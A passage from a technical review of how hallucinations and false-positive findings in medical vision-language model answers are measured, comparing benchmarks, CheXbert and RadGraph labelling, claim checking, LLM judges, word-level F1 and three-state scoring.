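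In another task, the researchers replaced the chest X-ray with an unrelated image, such as a picture of a retina. GPT-4V detected the mismatch in 97.8% of cases and CheXagent in 15.4%. CheXagent had the lowest hallucination rate in reports, but it still answered questions about the wrong image.

The most recent of these tests is Multi-Med, introduced in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026). Its 1,000 questions cover CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, heart tracings and pathology images. A quarter are ordinary questions, and another quarter pair a question with the wrong type of image. The rest contain either a hidden false assumption or an explicit false claim.

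| Model | Ordinary questions | False assumption | Explicit false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.2% | 10.8% | 0.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 51.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.2% | 70.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 83.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.8% | 92.0% | 38.0% |

The first three models have identical accuracy on ordinary questions, but MedGemma-27B handled 175 of the 250 false assumptions correctly and MedGemma-4B only six. All ten models had difficulty with explicit false claims, averaging 15.8% accuracy. These are accuracy scores rather than recall scores, but the same problem applies to both. A good result on questions about what is in an image doesn't show how a model handles things absent from it.

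GPT-4o is the only closed model Cao and Peng tested, and ProbMed, MedVH and MedHEval include no newer one. These results therefore don't measure the hallucination rates of the strongest current models.

*MedObvious* (2026) tests some newer models on finding the odd one out in a grid of medical images, and reports accuracy separately for positive and negative items. The negative items are presumably grids with no odd image.

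| Model | Positive items | Negative items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.1% | 14.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 74.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9% | 2.9% |

If that reading is right, all three models usually report a problem where there is none. GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash are small, fast models, so larger ones may do better.

Qwen3-VL-8B's 2.9% is far below its 92.0% on false assumptions in Multi-Med. The tasks differ, and the way a test lets a model reject a faulty question can also affect the score. When Gu and colleagues changed the option for rejecting a question to "None of the above", LLaVA rejected many more faulty questions and GPT-4V rejected fewer.

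## Ways of counting false positives in free text

Zhang and colleagues left false positives out of their question-answering score because they considered it too difficult to tell which extra findings in a written answer are hallucinations. *ClinFusion* notes more specifically that if a model reports something about a part of the body that the reference report never mentions, the text alone can't show whether the model invented the finding or the radiologist chose not to record it.

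They still count false positives, but they narrow the task first. An LLM reads the reference report and extracts the reason for the scan and the areas of the body covered, under instructions not to reveal any findings. The model under test gets this information before it writes. In one CT example, a model without this information reported an enlarged heart, an enlarged spleen and bone lesions, none of which the reference report addressed. Withholding the information lowered the scores of both models in the comparison and nearly eliminated the difference between them.

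One drawback is that the list of areas comes from the reference report, so it may hint at where the abnormalities are. In medical VQA, the question itself often limits what the answer can cover. "Which lobe is the lesion in?" leaves little room for claims that nobody can check, but "What abnormalities are seen in the image?" leaves a lot, so the objection is strongest for broad questions.

### Labelling a fixed list of findings

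For chest X-rays, the easiest approach is to run a labelling program such as CheXbert on both the answer and the radiologist's report. CheXbert marks each of 14 conditions as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. A condition marked present only in the answer is a false positive, so the evaluator can calculate precision, which Zhang and colleagues' question-answering score does not measure.

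The evaluator must decide whether uncertain labels count as present or absent, and both rules penalize hedging. Suppose the reference is atelectasis and the answer is "possible atelectasis, pneumonia or edema". If uncertain labels count as present, recall is 100% but precision is 33%. If they count as absent, the answer has no positive labels and recall is zero.

CheXbert agreed well with Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' hand labels, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it independently overlooks 6% of the findings in each text and makes no other errors. A model that always named exactly the reference findings would then have a measured precision and recall of 94%. A labeler this accurate can separate models with precisions of 40% and 70%, but not models that differ by one or two points.

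CheXbert runs on an evaluator's own computer with no fee per answer, so it is feasible to label all 78,124 test answers for Medical-CXR-VQA. Its labels don't cover location or severity, so it is of little use for location, type and level questions.

RadGraph covers more findings than CheXbert but still fits them into a fixed scheme. *ClinFusion* points out that RadGraph gives no credit for "the liver appears enlarged" when the reference is "hepatomegaly is present", although they mean the same thing. RadGraph can also give longer reports higher scores. The researchers prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to write longer reports, then scored the normal and long versions with RadGraph-F1 and with an LLM judge that counts false findings.

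| Measure and dataset | Normal reports | Long reports |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph-F1, CheXpert-Plus | 11.8 | 18.8 |
| RadGraph-F1, IU-Xray | 16.3 | 33.0 |
| F1 from the LLM judge, CheXpert-Plus | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| F1 from the LLM judge, IU-Xray | 36.7 | 33.6 |

RadGraph-F1 rose sharply even though F1 counts unmatched items as false positives. This is less surprising given that, as shown earlier, an extra claim raises expected F1 if its chance of matching is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 11.8%, that threshold is about 6%. F1 therefore does little to prevent padding when scores are low, which is a good reason to report precision separately.

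The researchers describe the long reports as lower in quality. But the radiologists in their study ranked reports from other systems, so the judge's lower scores are not independent evidence that the long reports are worse.

### Splitting answers into claims

Claim-based measures can handle findings that are not on any fixed list. One is DocLens, which Jhaveri and colleagues used as a training reward for clinical notes. An LLM splits the reference and the model's text into claims. It then measures recall by checking the reference claims against the model's text, and precision by checking the model's claims against the source.

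In that study, the source was the doctor-patient conversation that the note summarised, so the judge could check the note against everything that was said. The source for an X-ray answer is the image, which a text-only LLM can't process. RadFact, which Microsoft researchers introduced with the report-writing model MAIRA-2 in 2024, compares the generated report with the radiologist's report in both directions. A true finding that the radiologist left out therefore counts against the model, as it usually does with CheXbert.

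The result also depends on how the LLM splits the text. If the reference is "small left pleural effusion" and the answer is "moderate left pleural effusion", precision is zero when the answer counts as one claim, but 67% when the effusion, its side and its size count as three.

Correct statements about normal findings can raise an answer's precision without removing its errors. An answer with one correct finding and one false one has a precision of 50%. If it also says that the heart is normal in size, the bones are intact and there is no pneumothorax, and the reference report contains the same statements, precision rises to 80%. An evaluator can prevent this by calculating precision over abnormal findings only.

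Claim checking costs more than labelling because it needs several LLM requests per answer. Jhaveri and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the reference claims once and stored them for reuse, but every new answer still needs splitting and checking. If each check is a separate request, scoring an answer with three claims against a reference with two takes six requests, one to split the answer and five to check the claims. At that rate, the Medical-CXR-VQA test split would need about 469,000 requests.

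A random sample of 1,000 questions would need only 6,000. With 3,000 claims and a precision near 50%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, or somewhat more because claims in the same answer are not independent. An evaluator can therefore estimate precision fairly well without checking every answer.

### What the judge's prompt asks for

An LLM judge usually needs one request per answer. It receives the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a mark. *SURE-VQA* (Kahl, Erkan and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing medical VQA models on unfamiliar kinds of data, reduces the number of requests by giving exact matches full marks without calling the judge, Google's Gemma model.

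Whether a judge counts false positives depends largely on its instructions. *ClinFusion* (2026) includes hallucination in the judge's prompt for its written reports, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) do the same for *LoMeVQA*, a set of questions about how a patient's chest X-rays change over time.

| Prompt | Output | Instruction about extra content |
|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues, closed questions | 0 or 1 | Accept a correct answer that includes irrelevant details |
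| Kahl and colleagues, open questions | 1 to 5 | No specific rule |
| *ClinFusion*, open questions | Correct or incorrect | No specific rule |
| Wu and colleagues, open questions | 0 to 10 | Mark down hallucinations and unrelated areas |
| *ClinFusion*, reports | Three lists of findings | List every abnormality the reference denies or omits |

The closed-question prompt in *SURE-VQA* instructs the judge to accept a correct answer "even if it includes additional, irrelevant details". If the question is whether a scan is a CT or an MRI, and the correct answer is CT, then "a CT showing a large tumour" should get full marks even if there is no tumour. The judge handles synonyms better than a word-matching program does, but this instruction gives it the same bias as recall-only scoring. That is defensible if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model answered the question.

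A separate prompt covers questions that offer two options when both or neither may apply. It repeats the instruction to ignore extra details, but an answer of "both" gets only half a mark when only one option is correct, whereas recall would give it full marks. So the judge penalises a false positive if it is one of the options in the question, but has no instruction to penalise one elsewhere in the answer.

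The open-question prompt uses a scale of one to five stars and mentions inaccuracies and discrepancies, but it has no rule for false claims added to a correct answer, so two judges could reasonably score such an answer differently. The open-question judge in *ClinFusion* checks only whether the answer has a similar meaning to the reference or is a valid alternative, so it also has no rule for added false claims.

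Wu and colleagues use a DeepSeek model to check the direction of change, then wrong or hallucinated content, and then the level of detail. In one example, the reference answer was that neither X-ray showed an acute problem and nothing had changed. Lingshu-7B's answer falsely described heart failure that had since resolved, and it scored 2 out of 10. Qwen3-VL-8B's answer correctly reported no change and added a long list of normal findings, and it scored 9 after a small deduction for length.

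The judge in this example separated an invented disease from harmless detail, which a word count can't do. But a single score doesn't show how many false claims an answer contains, since a 5 could result from a hallucination, a missed finding or a description of the wrong area. The prompt is also inconsistent, capping contradictory answers at "20/100" on a scale of 0 to 10 and assigning the scores 2, 5, 7 and 9 to two grades each.

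The report prompt in *ClinFusion* is more useful for counting. GPT-4.1 lists the abnormalities that the model matched, missed and hallucinated. The paper's worked example has five matched, two missed and three hallucinated abnormalities, for a precision of 62.5% and a recall of 71.4%. A radiologist can read the lists and challenge individual entries. However, the hallucinated list includes both abnormalities that the reference rules out and those it doesn't mention, so a true finding missing from the reference still counts as a hallucination.

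### How well judges agree with doctors

Kahl and colleagues compared Gemma's marks with those of five people, whom they don't describe as clinicians. They used 100 open questions from each of three datasets, leaving out exact matches. Gemma's rank correlation with the human ratings was higher than that of the best word-matching measure by 0.15 on SLAKE and by 0.21 on OVQA, a set of questions about bone and joint images.

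On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, word-matching measures did better than Gemma by 0.03 to 0.08. The reference answers to open questions are comma-separated lists drawn from a fixed set of labels, which suits word matching. The study didn't test the closed-question prompts, so it provides no evidence that people agree with a judge told to ignore extra details.

The evidence from doctors' ratings is for other kinds of images. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic measures with expert ratings of answers to medical questions. Two dermatologists rated answers about skin photographs, and two doctors from general surgery and emergency medicine rated answers about wounds. The text questions came from an older competition, with existing ratings. The table gives the average of each measure's three correlation coefficients with the experts' overall ratings of the English answers.

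| Measure | Skin images | Wound images | Text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Prometheus, a model trained to judge answers | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| BERTScore, best-matching reference | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The three general-purpose judges agreed with the experts much better than ROUGE-1 did, but their correlation with the experts was modest, at about 0.4. When comparing two systems' answers to a question, these judges reached the same verdict as the experts (win, loss or tie) in 58% to 65% of cases. On the text questions, BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning that takes less computation, had about the same correlation as the judges, but its results matched the experts' verdicts in only 29% of cases, compared with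 62% to 65% for the judges.

GPT-4o and Gemini also wrote some of the image answers they judged, which could have biased them towards their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 wrote none and had similar correlations, so this bias is unlikely to explain most of the result.

The doctors also rated factual accuracy separately and could depart from the references when they disagreed with them. This makes their ratings more relevant to false positives than Adlakha and colleagues' correctness marks, which ignored extra material. The three general-purpose judges' scores correlated with the factual-accuracy ratings at between 0.32 and 0.39. The judges were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

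*ClinFusion* has the best of these comparisons for radiology. Six radiologists ranked reports from four systems on 300 cases, a third of them chest X-rays and the rest CT scans. F1 calculated from the judge's three lists had a rank correlation of 0.511 with the radiologists' ranking, the highest of 11 measures. It was highest for the radiologists' preferred report in 55.5% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Such a judge can help compare systems over many cases, but its score for a single report is unreliable.

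### Word-level F1

Word-level F1 costs almost nothing and always gives the same result, but it can't tell a false claim from harmless wording. If the reference is "left pleural effusion" and the patient has no other abnormality, it ranks these answers in the wrong order:

| Answer | Correct? | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "No left pleural effusion" | No | 86% |
| "Left pleural effusion and right pneumothorax" | Partly | 67% |
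| "The image shows a pleural effusion on the left side" | Yes | 46% |

The only fully correct answer scores lowest because it is the longest. False findings lower the score only as much as the same number of harmless words would.

Even so, among the word-matching measures that Kahl and colleagues compared, F1 had the highest average correlation with human ratings. Adlakha and colleagues found that recall agreed with human judgments better than F1 did, but they tested chat models that often wrote full sentences. Kahl and colleagues mainly studied models fine-tuned on the datasets, which tend to copy the short style of the references. Word-level F1 is therefore a reasonable choice when a model gives a short final answer or a plain list. When a model answers in ordinary sentences, F1 often lowers the score for harmless extra words rather than for false claims.

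### Supported, contradicted or unknown

With any of these methods, an evaluator can sort claims into those the reference supports, those it contradicts, and those it doesn't address, rather than counting every unlisted claim as false. CheXbert's labels already allow this three-way split if the evaluator has the full report or a record of absent findings.

Wu and colleagues used an LLM to clean their dataset. It identified the finding in each generated question, looked it up in the original reports, and labelled the generated answer consistent, contradictory or uncertain. If the reports didn't mention the finding, it labelled the answer uncertain. An evaluator could apply the same steps to each claim in a model's answer.

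They also had people review 900 question–answer pairs, 300 for each of three tasks. The totals below combine the tasks and count both contradictory and uncertain pairs as rejected.

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| LLM check accepted | 727 | 37 |
| LLM check rejected | 76 | 60 |

People disagreed with 5% of the check's acceptances and 56% of its rejections. Wrong rejections do little harm when building a dataset, because the researchers only lose some usable questions. In scoring, they could mean that most penalties fell on acceptable claims. People accepted 89% of the pairs in this sample, so the problem would be smaller for a model that made many false claims.

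Some disagreements come from borderline findings. In one rejected pair, one report described the heart size as "top-normal" and a later one described it as normal. The generated answer described this as an improvement, which the check marked as a contradiction because the change wasn't meaningful. Doctors might also disagree about whether such a change is meaningful.

Let S, C and U be the numbers of supported, contradicted and unknown claims. If the labels are right, precision must lie between two limits:

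Lowest precision = S / (S + C + U)

Highest precision = (S + U) / (S + C + U)

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 500 are supported, 100 contradicted and 400 unknown. Its precision is between 50% and 90%. A radiologist could narrow this range by checking a random sample of 50 unknown claims against the images. If 20 were true, the estimated precision would be (500 + 0.4 × 400) / 1,000, or 66%, with a margin of about five points.

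The score S / (S + C), which is 83% here, leaves out the unknown claims. A model could therefore add any number of claims about things not in the reference without lowering its score, so evaluators who use this score should also report the number of unknown claims.

More reference answers can also reduce that number. Yim and colleagues have 926 reference answers for the 100 skin questions in their test set, so a claim missing from one doctor's answer may appear in another's. Collecting these answers is expensive, and for X-rays it would require several radiologists to describe the same image.

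A score can separate missing claims from wrong ones and still leave some false positives uncounted. *OpenMedReason* turns the reference reasoning into a checklist, then measures how many items a model addresses and how many of those it gets right. If a model addresses 80% of the items and is right about 75% of those, it scores 60%. A model no longer gets credit for naming a finding while denying it, but the score still doesn't penalize claims outside the checklist. Zhu and colleagues' three-state training reward, by contrast, subtracts points for wrong content.

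### One answer under each method

Suppose the radiologist's report reads "Left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." The model answers, "There is a left pleural effusion, a right pneumothorax and a healed rib fracture." The fracture is visible in the image, but the radiologist didn't mention it. Two of the model's three claims are true, so its actual precision is 67%.

| Method | What it counts | Result |
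|---|---|---|
| Label recall | 1 match, extra claims ignored | Recall 100% |
| CheXbert labels, unmentioned findings treated as absent | 1 true positive, 2 false positives | Precision 33%, recall 100% |
| Claims checked in both directions | 1 of 3 answer claims and 1 of 2 reference claims supported | Precision 33%, recall 50% |
| LLM judge told to ignore extra details | Effusion correct | Full marks |
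| LLM judge that lists hallucinations | 1 matched, 2 hallucinated | Precision 33%, recall 100% |
| Three-state scoring | 1 supported, 1 contradicted, 1 unknown | Precision between 33% and 67% |

The table assumes that every program and judge follows its rules without error. Claim checking gives a lower recall because "no pneumothorax" is also a claim in the reference, and the answer contradicts it. The invented pneumothorax therefore lowers both precision and recall.

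The methods differ most in how their scores change when the model improves. Precision under CheXbert labels rises from 33% to 50% if the model stops inventing the pneumothorax, but it rises by the same amount if the model stops reporting the real fracture. Three-state scoring distinguishes the two changes, because precision is between 50% and 100% without the pneumothorax and exactly 50% without the fracture. Developers who use CheXbert precision to choose between versions could end up with a model that reports fewer true findings.

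### What evaluators could report at little cost

Researchers who prefer recall could keep it and also report a few other measures. The simplest is answer length, such as the median number of words and the average number of findings named. A program can count words without extra work, and if answers have become much longer, readers would know that a gain in recall may come from saying more.

Precision is more informative, even if it covers only the 14 conditions that CheXbert recognises or comes from a sample of answers. The number of false claims per image is also useful, because precision doesn't show how much a reader has to check. A model that names two findings per image, one of them false, has the same precision as a model that names ten with five false, but the second gives the reader five false findings to rule out instead of one.

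An evaluator could also report the share of normal images on which the model names at least one abnormality. Recall can miss these errors. If the reference list is empty, TP + FN is zero and recall is undefined, so the image is left out of the score no matter how many diseases the model wrongly reports. If the reference is the word "normal", the answer "normal heart size, with pneumonia in the left lung" matches it. Incomplete references are much less of a problem on normal images, since a radiologist who calls the whole image normal has implicitly ruled out most abnormalities.

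An evaluator can check how easily a model could exploit the scoring rule by scoring an answer that names every finding. MIMIC-CXR-VQA has 110 possible labels. When the reference answer contains two of them, a fixed list of all 110 has a recall of 100%, a precision of 1.8% and an F1 of 3.6%. The evaluator can calculate these scores from the reference labels without running a model.

Kahl and colleagues make a similar case for simple baselines. On OVQA's closed questions, models they trained without images averaged 72%, and answering each question with its most common training answer scored 73.6%. Most of the fine-tuning methods they tested scored about 18 points higher than the models without images. Without those baselines, a reader could easily credit the whole score to the models' ability to interpret images.

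Evaluators should also check their scoring program against human marking. Kahl and colleagues used 100 answers per dataset, a manageable number for a few clinicians. The sample should include long answers and answers that combine a correct finding with a false one, and the clinicians should mark each answer in full. Publishing the models' answers with the scores would let other researchers count false positives themselves.
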